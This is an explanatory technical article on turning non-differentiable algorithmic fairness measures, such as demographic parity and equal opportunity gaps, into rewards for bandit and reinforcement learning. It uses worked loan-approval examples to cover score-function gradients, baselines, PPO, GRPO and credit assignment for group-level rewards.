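# Using non-differentiable fairness measures as rewards in bandit and reinforcement learning

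## What makes a fairness measure impossible to differentiate?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions affect different groups of people, and of how to change the systems that make those decisions. Banks use these systems to score loan applicants, employers use them to screen job candidates, and some courts consult their estimates of whether a defendant will reoffend. To compare such systems, researchers use fairness measures, which are numbers computed from the decisions. Most common measures are based on counts, such as how many women and how many men got a loan. Machine learning models usually learn by following derivatives, but a count of decisions has no useful derivative. One way around this is to use the measure as a reward, a number that the model tries to increase by trial and error.

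### Four definitions of fairness

Suppose ten people apply for a loan, five from group A and five from group B. A model estimates each person's chance of repaying as a score between 0 and 1, and the bank approves everyone who scores above 0.5.

| Group | Scores | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 | 3 of 5 |
| B | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 2 of 5 |

Write Ŷ = 1 for an approval and Ŷ = 0 for a refusal, Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay and Y = 0 for one who would not, and G for the applicant's group. Demographic parity, which many papers call statistical parity, demands equal approval rates:

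Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The demographic parity gap is the difference, usually absolute, between the two groups' rates of positive decisions. For the ten applicants, it is 3/5 − 2/5 = 0.2.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to this definition. A lender can satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. And where the groups really do repay at different rates, the definition rules out even a perfect predictor. They proposed equalised odds instead, which compares like with like:

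Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

When y = 1, the two sides are true positive rates, the share of good payers who get the loan. When y = 0, they are false positive rates, the share of future defaulters who get it. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that requires the two sides to be equal only when y = 1. The equal opportunity gap is the difference between the two true positive rates.

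These measures can give conflicting results for the same decisions. Suppose that only the four highest scorers in group A and the two highest in group B would repay. The true positive rates are then 3/4 for group A and 2/2 for group B, an equal opportunity gap of 0.25. Group A fares worse on this measure, although it has the higher approval rate. The false positive rates are both zero. Anyone who turns fairness into a reward therefore has to choose between such measures themselves first.

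Individual fairness, the requirement that similar people be treated similarly, compares people rather than groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave it a precise form. Their classifier M assigns to each person x a probability distribution over outcomes, Mx. A metric d(x, x′) between 0 and 1 records how different two people are for the task at hand. The classifier is fair if

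D(Mx, Mx′) ≤ d(x, x′) for every pair of people x and x′

where D is a distance between distributions. For a yes-or-no decision D can simply be the difference between the two people's chances of approval. A hard threshold sits badly with this condition. Applicants who score 0.49 and 0.51 have approval chances of 0 and 1, so D = 1, and the condition fails unless the metric counts them as wholly unlike. Dwork and colleagues work with randomised classifiers, which can let the chance of approval rise gradually. Where the metric should come from is the weak point of the definition, and they say as much. They imagined that a regulator might impose one or a civil rights organisation propose one.

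A bank that refuses every applicant satisfies all four definitions. Fairness measures therefore make sense as training goals only together with some measure of accuracy.

### Why the derivative vanishes

A model such as a neural network contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, which the letter θ stands for collectively. Training starts from a loss L(θ), a number that grows as the model's outputs get worse. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The training program then moves all the parameters a small step in the opposite direction,

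θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this many times. The method needs to know only which way the loss slopes at the current point. If the slope is zero, the parameters stay where they are.

Now let the loss be the bank's demographic parity gap. The bank turns each score into a decision, which is 1 if the score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A function that is 1 when a condition holds and 0 when it does not is called an indicator function. This one is flat on both sides of the threshold and jumps at the threshold, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined.

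If a change in θ raises the score of the group B applicant at 0.4 to 0.45 or 0.49, that applicant is closer to a loan, but the approval rates remain 3/5 and 2/5 and the gap remains 0.2. Once the score passes 0.5, group B's rate jumps to 3/5 and the gap disappears. If instead the group B applicant at 0.6 falls below the threshold, the gap doubles to 0.4. In both cases the gradient is zero until the score crosses the threshold, so the training program cannot use it to tell the helpful change from the harmful one.

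Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, describe hard-decision fairness measures as having "zero gradients almost everywhere". Jumps in a measure's value are a separate problem. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, wanted to train a mortgage model so that rejected applicants in two groups would need similar effort to win approval later. Their measure averages over the rejected applicants, and as training shifts the scores, people enter and leave that set one at a time, so the disparity changes abruptly. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) adds that a 0.5 threshold inside a fairness constraint also destroys convexity, which guarantees that any local minimum is the global minimum.

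Counting more people does not help. With 5,000 applicants in each group, one crossing moves a group's approval rate by only 1/5,000, and from a distance the graph of the gap looks like a slope. Between crossings it is still exactly flat. (In an unlimited population with a continuous spread of scores, the approval rate really would vary smoothly with the threshold. But a training program has a finite sample, and what it differentiates is the count on that sample.)

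Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, showed how widely the problem reaches. They define the positive rate of a model f on a dataset D as

p⁺(D) = (number of x in D with f(x) ≥ 0) / |D|

where |D| is the size of the dataset. Demographic parity compares this rate across groups. Equal opportunity compares it across the members of each group who deserve a favourable decision, and equalised odds does the same again for those who do not. Every one of these rates is an average of indicator functions, which Cotter and colleagues call "not even semi-differentiable": at the jump, even a one-sided slope need not exist.

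Argmax and sorting behave in the same way. Argmax picks the option with the highest score. If three options score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it picks the first, and it still does at 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2. The choice can change only when another option's score reaches the highest one. Sorting relies on counting, because an item's position in a ranking is one plus the number of items that score higher. Suppose the bank replaces its threshold with a budget for exactly five loans and funds the five highest-scoring applicants. These are the same three people in group A and two in group B as before. The applicant at 0.4 in group B now has to overtake the one at 0.6 before any decision changes.

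A popular remedy is to train on a smooth penalty, or surrogate, that stands in for the measure and can be differentiated. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026), for example, replaces the indicators with a smooth rising curve. Training by reward keeps the jump and tries to improve the model without differentiating the measure.

### Three obstacles under one name

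In papers about fairness measures, "non-differentiable" often refers to one of three different obstacles, and a method that removes one may not remove the others.

*No useful derivative.* The bank knows the formula for its gap and can compute the value exactly. It lacks only a slope.

Sometimes the measure is a black box that nobody can write down, and its value comes from an outside judge. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness with Cooperative Contextual Bandits* (Hu and Rangwala, 2020) cites earlier work that relies on a human auditor to point out violations of individual fairness. The auditor's opinion might change smoothly as the scores change, but the learner cannot use this smoothness because it receives only verdicts, not a formula. Without a formula, there is also no known step to replace with a smooth curve.

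The demographic parity gap is calculated from many decisions, so no single decision has one. The bank can ask whether it was right to refuse the applicant at 0.4 in group B, but that refusal has no gap of its own. A measure can describe a group of people and still be differentiable. The mean scores of the two groups are 0.60 and 0.44, and the difference of 0.16 describes ten people together but has a derivative with respect to every score. Conversely, whether one hard decision was correct concerns only one person but has no useful derivative.

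The group obstacle also causes problems in practice, because most training programs save computation by working through small random batches of data. Cotter and colleagues point out that a rate depends on the entire dataset, so even checking whether a constraint holds means going through all of it. Small batches can also overstate the gap. If the bank draws one applicant at random from each group and computes the gap for that pair, the result is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.52, more than twice the true gap of 0.2.

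The demographic parity gap for the ten applicants is flat and is computed for the whole group, but it is not a black box. A measure can serve as a reward even if it has no useful derivative or is a black box, because the learner needs only the reward's value. Hu and Rangwala give this as the advantage of their approach: the fairness criterion "does not need to be differentiable". But a reward computed from the whole set of decisions (a set-level reward) does not by itself show which decisions raised it and which lowered it.

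### How classification becomes a bandit problem

In learning from rewards, a policy is a rule that gives each possible decision a probability based on what is known about the case. The probability of decision a for case x is written π(a | x). A reward is a number that the learner receives after a decision and tries to make large on average. The bank's threshold is a policy that uses only probabilities of 0 and 1. Another policy could instead approve each applicant with a probability equal to their score. Its expected approval rates would be 0.60 in group A and 0.44 in group B, and they would change with every small change in a score, even though each decision is still yes or no. This makes it possible to train a policy with the score-function gradient, an estimate computed from rewards and the derivatives of the policy's probabilities.

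In a contextual bandit, each case is decided once and the decision does not affect later cases. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) describes one round as follows. The learner observes a context, such as an applicant's file, and chooses an action, such as approving the loan. (Actions are often called arms, after "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine.) It then finds out how good or bad that action was, but learns nothing about the actions it did not choose, so it has to explore, which means sometimes trying an action that does not currently look best.

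A Markov decision process, the more general setting of reinforcement learning, has states, actions and rewards, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The learner tries to maximise the total reward over a sequence, so an action with a small immediate reward may be worth taking for the state it leads to. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2024), in *Balancing the Scales*, treat a contextual bandit as a Markov decision process that ends after one step, which let them run two standard reinforcement learning algorithms on ordinary classification tasks. Lending only roughly fits this one-step setting. As Fang and colleagues note, a refusal can leave people without the money they need to improve their credit, and the lender's decisions also shape the data it trains its next model on.

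It is easy to turn a labelled dataset into a bandit problem, and Bietti and colleagues did so with more than 500 datasets. Each example's features become the context, and the possible labels become the actions. The program picks a label and receives a loss of 0 if it is correct and 1 if it is wrong, while the losses for the other labels stay hidden. Eshuijs and colleagues instead use a reward of +1 for a correct label and −1 for an incorrect one, before any adjustment for fairness. For the bank, the actions are "approve" and "refuse", and the reward depends on whether the decision matches what the applicant would have done.

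The bandit version lets the designer use any number as the reward, including one with a fairness term. The drawback is that the dataset contains the right answer for every example, and with more than two labels the bandit version hides much of that information from the learner. In practice, this information is often missing anyway. A bank that refuses an applicant, for example, never finds out whether that person would have repaid.

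Much of the work on "fair bandits" addresses a different question, fairness between the options chosen. For example, *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) requires that a learner never favour a worse applicant over a better one while it is still finding out which is which, but does not require equal approval rates between groups.

### The Adult and COMPAS datasets

Fairness experiments most often use two datasets, Adult and COMPAS. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 500 articles on fairness and found 118 uses of Adult and 81 of COMPAS.

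The Adult dataset contains responses to a March 1994 US population survey and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (2021) criticises that cut-off as arbitrary. It lay at the 88th percentile of income for Black people and the 89th for women, so nearly nine in ten people in each group fall below it. With a cut-off near $25,000, achieving demographic parity or equal opportunity reduces accuracy considerably more than it does at $50,000, so the measured trade-off between fairness and accuracy on Adult depends partly on an arbitrary choice of cut-off.

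COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica assembled the dataset of the same name to study whether those defendants reoffended within two years. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica applied a two-year cut-off only to people who did not reoffend, and so kept too many reoffenders in the data.

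## How can a reward without a derivative train a model?

To train by reward, we first replace the bank's threshold with a randomised policy. Each decision is still either an approval or a refusal, but a small change in θ can make approval slightly more likely. This slightly changes the average reward, which therefore has a derivative with respect to θ even if the reward itself has none.

### Randomised decisions have smooth averages

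If the bank approves each of the ten applicants with a probability equal to their score, the expected approval rates are 0.60 and 0.44, a gap of 0.16. Each rate is the mean of five probabilities, so the derivative of the gap is 1/5 for each probability in group A and −1/5 for each in group B. If training raises the group B applicant at 0.4 to 0.45, the gap falls to 0.15. Under the threshold, the same change had no effect. (An absolute gap has a kink where the two rates are equal, but it has a slope everywhere else.)

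Each applicant still gets a yes or a no, so the gap on any one day is 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on. The average absolute gap over every possible set of ten decisions is about 0.24. This is larger than 0.16 because chance differences between the groups no longer cancel when the bank ignores their sign. This average is also smooth, because the probability of each set of decisions is a product of ten smooth probabilities. But if the bank returns to its threshold after training, it uses a different policy, whose gap on these applicants is 0.2.

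### The score-function gradient, line by line

Take one applicant with file x. The policy draws a decision a with probability π(a | x), which depends on θ, and the decision earns a reward r(a). The expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ π(a | x) r(a)

where the sum runs over the possible decisions. Only the probabilities contain θ, so differentiation leaves the rewards alone:

∇J(θ) = Σ r(a) ∇π(a | x)

In this line r(a) is just a number that multiplies a derivative. It could come from a formula full of jumps or from an auditor's verdict. The remaining steps turn the sum into an average over decisions that the policy makes, so that a program can estimate it by drawing some. Multiply and divide each term by π(a | x):

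∇J(θ) = Σ π(a | x) r(a) [∇π(a | x) / π(a | x)]

By the rule for differentiating a logarithm, the fraction in brackets equals ∇log π(a | x). Therefore

∇J(θ) = Σ π(a | x) r(a) ∇log π(a | x) = E[r(a) ∇log π(a | x)]

where E stands for the average over decisions drawn from the policy. To estimate the gradient, the program draws a decision, observes its reward and multiplies the two factors in the last brackets. One such product may be far off, but the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. Statisticians call ∇log π the score, which is where the name "score-function gradient" comes from. It has nothing to do with the applicants' scores.

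Suppose the policy has a single parameter θ and approves with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), currently 0.7. The derivative of the log-probability is then 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 for an approval and −0.7 for a refusal. The reward is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. Multiplying the reward by the derivative gives 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 with probability 0.7 and 0 × (−0.7) = 0 with probability 0.3, so the average is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Direct differentiation gives the same answer, because the expected reward here is the approval probability, whose derivative is 0.7 × 0.3.

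The formula is much older than its use in fairness. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) traces it to several groups in the 1960s, one of which was working on the design of stable nuclear reactors. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the name REINFORCE to a family of learning rules based on it. For a single decision the rule is

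θ ← θ + η r(a) ∇log π(a | x)

with a plus sign because the program is now climbing towards a higher reward. A decision that earned a large reward becomes more likely. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) recommends the estimator for losses that are discrete or black boxes, two of the obstacles that fairness measures present.

Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) note in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* that the method requires the policy's probabilities to vary continuously with θ, although the reward may jump. A hard threshold doesn't meet this condition because it gives its chosen decision a probability of 1. The logarithm of that probability is 0, and its gradient is also 0 as long as changing θ moves nobody across the threshold.

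The formula can also fail when θ determines which outcomes are possible. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* gives the example of averaging a number drawn uniformly between 0 and θ. The average is θ/2, so its slope is 1/2, but the score-function formula gives −1/2. The formula accounts for existing outcomes becoming less likely as θ grows, but omits the new outcomes at the upper edge. Policies built on the curve 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), or on the softmax, its counterpart for many options, avoid this problem because they give every decision a nonzero probability whatever the value of θ.

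### When the reward itself contains the parameters

The second line of the derivation relied on r(a) containing no θ. If the reward does depend on θ, the product rule adds a term:

∇J(θ) = E[r(a, θ) ∇log π(a | x)] + E[∇r(a, θ)]

The first term covers the change in how often the policy makes each decision, and the second covers the change in what each decision is worth.

Leaving out the second term can reverse the direction of training. Suppose an approval earns 1 − p, where p is the policy's probability of approving, and a refusal earns nothing. The expected reward is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, so training should lower p if it starts at 0.7. The slope there is 1 − 2p = −0.4, the sum of 0.3 from the first term and −0.7 from the second. A program that uses only the first term raises p instead.

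A fairness reward has this problem when the designer computes it from the policy's probabilities, like the 0.16 gap above, because it then contains θ. A demographic parity gap counted from actual decisions contains no θ once those decisions are fixed, so the first term is enough.

Hu and Rangwala use a reward of this second type. They train one policy for each of two groups and run every applicant's file through both. The reward is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, minus λ times the KL divergence between the two policies' probabilities for that file. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the fairness weight λ sets how much unfairness counts against accuracy. The divergence depends on the policies' parameters, so the full gradient includes the term −λ∇KL. Their update rule multiplies the whole reward by ∇log π but omits this term.

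The opposite omission occurs in software for training language models. Developers often penalise a model for drifting from a reference model, measuring the drift by KL divergence, the average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over the model's own outputs y. Here θ affects both the outputs and the quantity being averaged. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that several open-source projects differentiate an estimate of the divergence, which keeps the second term and drops the first. For the simplest estimate, the second term averages to zero, so the penalty contributes only noise. In a test with 100 possible outputs, training on that noise increased the divergence.

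Automatic differentiation software can supply both terms, but only from the right expression. In their 2015 paper, Schulman and colleagues construct a stand-in function for this purpose. For one decision it is

r̂ log π(a | x) + r(a, θ)

where r̂ is the observed reward, which the software treats as a constant. Simply differentiating r(a, θ) log π(a | x) does not work, because it multiplies the reward's derivative by log π, a factor that does not belong there.

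### Baselines and variance

Subtracting a fixed amount b from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The subtraction contributes

E[b ∇log π(a | x)] = b Σ π(a | x) ∇log π(a | x) = b Σ ∇π(a | x) = b ∇ Σ π(a | x) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the derivative of their sum is zero. The amount b can differ between applicants, because x stays fixed throughout the calculation, but it cannot depend on the decision, because then it could not be moved outside the sum. An amount that does not depend on the decision is called a baseline.

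The individual samples do change, sometimes drastically. If we subtract 10 from both rewards in the worked case, an approval earns −9 and a refusal −10. The samples become −9 × 0.3 = −2.7 and −10 × (−0.7) = 7.0, and their average is still 0.7 × (−2.7) + 0.3 × 7.0 = 0.21. The table compares this baseline with others. Variance is the average squared distance of the samples from 0.21.

| Baseline | Sample after approval | Sample after refusal | Average | Variance |
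|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.019 |
| 10 | −2.7 | 7.0 | 0.21 | 19.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.034 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |

With a baseline of 10, every reward falls below the baseline, so each update makes the decision just taken less likely. Seven draws in ten move θ in the wrong direction, and the updates from the rarer refusals must offset them. Reducing the typical error of the averaged estimate to a tenth of the gradient takes about 43 draws without a baseline and about 45,000 with a baseline of 10.

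The usual baseline is the average reward, which is 0.7 here. In their 2015 paper, Schulman and colleagues say that it generally reduces the variance substantially. In this small example it does slightly worse than no baseline, because rewards of 1 and 0 already work well without one. But it cancels any constant added to all the rewards. If the rewards had been −9 and −10, their average would have been −9.3, and the samples would still have been 0.09 and 0.49. The best baseline, 0.3, makes both samples exactly right, but the program can calculate it only if it has the rewards of both decisions, in which case it doesn't need to draw samples.

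Baselines do not remove all the noise. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* points out that a reward with D separate terms can give a variance that grows with D². Many of those terms may be unrelated to the parameter in question, but each still adds noise because the estimator uses only the reward's total value. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) says the estimator ignores "all local geometry" of the function it is optimising.

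A second estimator, the pathwise derivative, writes the random outcome as a smooth function of θ and noise that does not depend on θ, then differentiates the reward through that function. It tends to have lower variance where both methods apply. But it requires the reward to vary continuously with θ for each fixed value of the noise, and a yes-or-no decision violates this requirement where it switches between yes and no.

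### When to sum and when to sample

For a single loan application, a program can write out the whole expectation. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient reduces to

∇J(θ) = [r(approve) − r(refuse)] ∇π(approve | x)

In the worked example, this is (1 − 0) × 0.21 = 0.21, with no random draw. Any baseline cancels in the subtraction. The rewards still don't have to be differentiable, so a non-differentiable reward is not in itself a reason to sample.

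Petit, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2019), in *All-Action Policy Gradient Methods*, explain why summing over the possible decisions helps. Some of the noise in a gradient estimate comes from which cases are in the batch, and the rest comes from which decision the policy draws for each case. Summing removes the second part. Their experiments used simulated robots, whose possible movements form a continuum and so can't all be listed. They instead drew several movements per situation and used a learned estimate of each movement's value. In the task where they measured it, the squared error of the gradient fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of movements drawn, until it reached a floor set by the errors in the learned estimate. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that the gradient calculation need not use the decision the system carries out.

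The sum requires the reward for every possible decision, including those the policy did not make. A labelled dataset can supply these rewards when the reward is accuracy, but a bank's records cannot. If a human auditor provides the reward, a second verdict on the same case takes as much work as the first.

Hu and Rangwala sampled decisions on labelled datasets with few enough options to list, as did Eshuijs and colleagues. Eshuijs and colleagues also trained ordinary supervised classifiers, which are trained directly on the right answers, on the same task of predicting which of 28 professions a person has from a short biography. The fairness measure was the gap in true positive rates between women and men, combined across professions. They tried four ways of weighting the examples to counter gender imbalance, and under all four the supervised classifier was more accurate and had a smaller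 gap than the policy trained on sampled decisions. With the weights that gave the best accuracy, the classifier reached 80.1% accuracy and a gap of 7.1 percentage points, against 79.2% and 8.5 points for the policy. The classifier also minimised a different loss, so sampling noise may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result gives no reason to sample decisions when the right answers are available.

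Sampling becomes worthwhile when there are too many possible outputs to list. Ten applicants, for example, can be ranked in 3,628,800 orders. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (Singh and Joachims, 2019) therefore estimates gradients from as few as ten sampled rankings per search query, with the average reward for that query as the baseline. Generated text has far more possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of length twenty. The possibilities also multiply when one reward covers a whole set of decisions, since even ten loan applications can be approved or denied in 1,024 combinations.

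### From REINFORCE to PPO

REINFORCE in its plain form is noisy, and it uses each observed reward for a single update. Actor-critic methods address the noise by learning a baseline. The actor is the policy. The critic is a second model, V(x), which predicts the average reward for case x under the current policy. For a one-step decision, the advantage is the reward minus this prediction:

A = r(a) − V(x)

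and the actor follows A ∇log π(a | x). The critic learns by ordinary gradient descent on the squared error (V(x) − r(a))². Since V(x) does not depend on the decision, the baseline identity applies, and a poor critic makes the gradient noisier without biasing it. That protection disappears if the critic's prediction replaces the reward instead of being subtracted from it. The learned estimate in the experiments of Petit and colleagues played this second role, and its errors therefore put a floor under the error of the gradient.

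Reusing data is harder. After one update the policy has changed, so the recorded decisions no longer come from it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that taking several steps on the same data often led to destructively large changes in the policy. Their method, PPO, maximises the objective

L(θ) = E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)]

The ratio ρ = π(a | x)/π_old(a | x) compares a decision's current probability with its probability when the program collected the data. It equals 1 at the start of the update, so the gradient of ρA there is A ∇log π(a | x), the actor-critic gradient. As the policy changes, ρ corrects for using decisions made by an older version.

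The function clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) returns ρ if it lies within the limits 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and the nearest limit otherwise. With ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. The clipped term is flat outside these limits, so its gradient is zero and it does not move the probability any further.

The minimum keeps that flatness only where it is useful. Suppose the old policy approved an applicant with probability 0.7 and the critic predicted a reward of 0.7. An approval with a reward of 1 then has an advantage of 0.3, and a refusal with a reward of 0 has an advantage of −0.7.

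| Decision drawn | Its probability, old → new | ρA | Clipped term | Minimum | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.7 → 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.36 | none |
| Approve | 0.7 → 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.21 | pushes the probability up |
| Refuse | 0.3 → 0.2 | −0.47 | −0.56 | −0.56 | none |
| Refuse | 0.3 → 0.45 | −1.05 | −0.84 | −1.05 | pushes the probability down |

In the first and third rows, the policy has already moved far in the direction that increases expected reward, and moving further no longer increases the objective. In the other two, it has moved the wrong way, perhaps because an update for other applicants changed shared parameters, but the slope remains, so training can move it back. Such updates can still push a probability past the limit, so clipping does not rule out large changes. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as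 a computationally light approximation to a "trust region", an explicit limit on how far the policy may move in one update.

The full objective usually includes two more terms. One subtracts the critic's squared error, so that the actor and critic can train together. The other adds a bonus for entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many decisions. This bonus keeps the policy exploring.

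Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2, 0.74 with the best version that used a KL penalty on large changes instead, and −0.39 with neither, although a single task made the last average negative. These tasks involve long sequences of movements and do not involve fairness, so the results are weak evidence about one-step decisions such as loans.

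GRPO, a more recent variant, has no critic. As Asadulaev and colleagues describe it, the program draws several outputs for the same input, subtracts their mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The mean is not strictly a baseline, because it includes the reward of the output being scored. With n outputs, including that reward multiplies the expected gradient before the division by (n − 1)/n, which changes the step size but not the direction. Tang and Munos avoid this by averaging only the other n − 1 rewards.

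PPO and GRPO both treat the advantage as a constant when they differentiate, so they can use a fairness measure that has jumps. Treating it as a constant also omits the gradient term E[∇r(a, θ)], which the programmer has to add separately if the reward depends directly on the parameters θ.

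## How can a gap between groups become a reward for single decisions?

The score-function gradient needs a reward for every decision, but the demographic parity gap is calculated from all ten decisions together. If the bank approves three people in group A and two in group B, some rule has to turn the gap of 0.2 into ten rewards. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it often arises in teams of robots that share one reward. In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) warn that a shared reward can lead to poor policies even in small teams.

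A designer can avoid the problem by leaving the gap out of training. Eshuijs and colleagues did this by basing each reward on whether the decision is correct and on a weight for the person's gender and profession. A designer who wants to optimise the gap itself has three main options.

### One reward for the whole batch

The simplest rule gives every decision in a batch the same reward. Write S for the batch of decisions and g(S) for group A's approval rate minus group B's. The shared reward is

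R(S) = −λ|g(S)|

where λ is the fairness weight. The policy draws each decision independently, so the probability of the whole batch is the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum. Treating the batch as one large decision therefore gives

∇E[R(S)] = E[R(S) Σ ∇log π(aᵢ | xᵢ)]

where the sum runs over the applicants i. Accuracy can stay outside this formula, with each decision earning its own reward for being correct.

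The shared reward is valid but not very informative. *CASI* (2026), which trains a model to write several search queries at once, points out that such a reward reflects only the outcome of the set the policy happened to produce. With λ = 1, the three approvals in group A and the two in group B all earn −0.2, although those in group A widened the gap and those in group B narrowed it. The program can learn this difference only over many batches, in which the gap tends to be larger when a particular person in group A gets a loan.

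Suppose the policy approves each applicant with a probability equal to their score. Changing one decision changes the absolute gap by 0.2, which is about as much as the gap varies by chance from batch to batch (a standard deviation of 0.19). With 1,000 applicants per group and the same mix of scores, one decision changes the gap by only 0.001, while the standard deviation is 0.019. When all applicants share the same parameters, the larger batch doesn't average the noise away, because the variation in the reward shrinks as the batch grows, but the reward multiplies a sum of ∇log π terms that grows at the same rate.

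### Each decision's own contribution

A second rule compares the batch with and without each decision:

cᵢ = R(S) − R(S without i)

If we remove an approved applicant from group A, that group's rate falls from 3/5 to 2/4 and the gap falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The approval's contribution is therefore −0.2 − (−0.1) = −0.1. Castellini and colleagues describe a variant that keeps the person in the batch and replaces the decision with a default, such as a refusal. The table shows both versions for the same ten decisions, with the third option, the linearised reward, in the last column.

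| Decision | Shared reward | Contribution, person removed | Contribution, refusal as default | Linearised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve in A | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Refuse in A | −0.2 | +0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve in B | −0.2 | +0.15 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Refuse in B | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The subtracted term does not depend on the decision about applicant i, so it is a baseline and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) uses the same argument to reward single images within a set.

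The choice of default can be awkward. If both groups have three approvals, the gap is zero and any change to a single decision would open a gap of 0.2. Yet with refusal as the default, only the approvals get credit for this. Castellini and colleagues instead subtract the average reward over the decisions that the policy might have made for that person. For a yes-or-no decision, the contribution becomes

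cᵢ = [1 − π(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × [R(S) − R(S with decision i reversed)]

and in the balanced batch approvals and refusals both earn a positive amount.

A program can compute each decision's contribution to a parity gap from a few counts. If an outside auditor scores the batch as a whole, the program needs either an additional verdict for every decision or a second model that predicts the verdicts. Castellini and colleagues tested both situations, a known reward function and a learned one, with simulated teams that had to spread out over landmarks on a grid. With the known function, the program learned good policies at every team size. With the learned function, it did equally well with three team members but worse with larger teams.

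Researchers disagree about whether to split a shared reward. *Poly-EPO* (2026), which trains language models to explore different lines of reasoning, rules out this kind of comparison on the grounds that all outputs in a set should share credit equally. For a parity gap this objection is weak, since subtracting a baseline does not change the goal of training. It applies better to methods that reshape the reward. *Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives larger shares of a group's diversity reward to the candidates that contributed more, and proves that the average reward stays the same. The gradient can still change, however, because each candidate's share depends on the candidate itself.

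### A fixed price for each approval

The third option uses the fact that an absolute value is a straight line on either side of zero. Suppose the bank knows that group A currently has the higher approval rate. Then the absolute gap is simply A's rate minus B's, and each approval adds a fixed amount to one of the two rates. The linearised reward is

- −λ/n for an approval in the favoured group
- +λ/n for an approval in the other group
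- 0 for a refusal

where n is the size of the applicant's group. With λ = 1 and five people in each group, the amounts are −0.2 and +0.2. For three approvals in A and two in B they add up to 3 × (−0.2) + 2 × 0.2 = −0.2, which is minus the gap.

Each decision now has its own reward, so the task is an ordinary contextual bandit. The bank knows the fairness reward of the decision it did not take, so it can sum over "approve" and "refuse" instead of sampling. The gradient of the expected fairness reward is exactly that of −λ times the expected gap, which is 0.16 here, as long as the sign of the gap is right.

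Equal opportunity considers only applicants who would repay, and n is the number of them in each group. In the earlier case, the true positive rates were 3/4 in A and 2/2 in B, so B was the favoured group. Approving an applicant who would repay therefore adds λ/4 to the reward if they are in A and subtracts λ/2 if they are in B.

The same idea works for other measures built from group rates. By the chain rule, the reward for an approval is the slope of the measure with respect to the group's rate, divided by n. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) applies this to sequences of decisions. It reduces the gradient of a fairness objective to a "fairness-aware advantage" for each decision and uses it in place of PPO's usual advantage.

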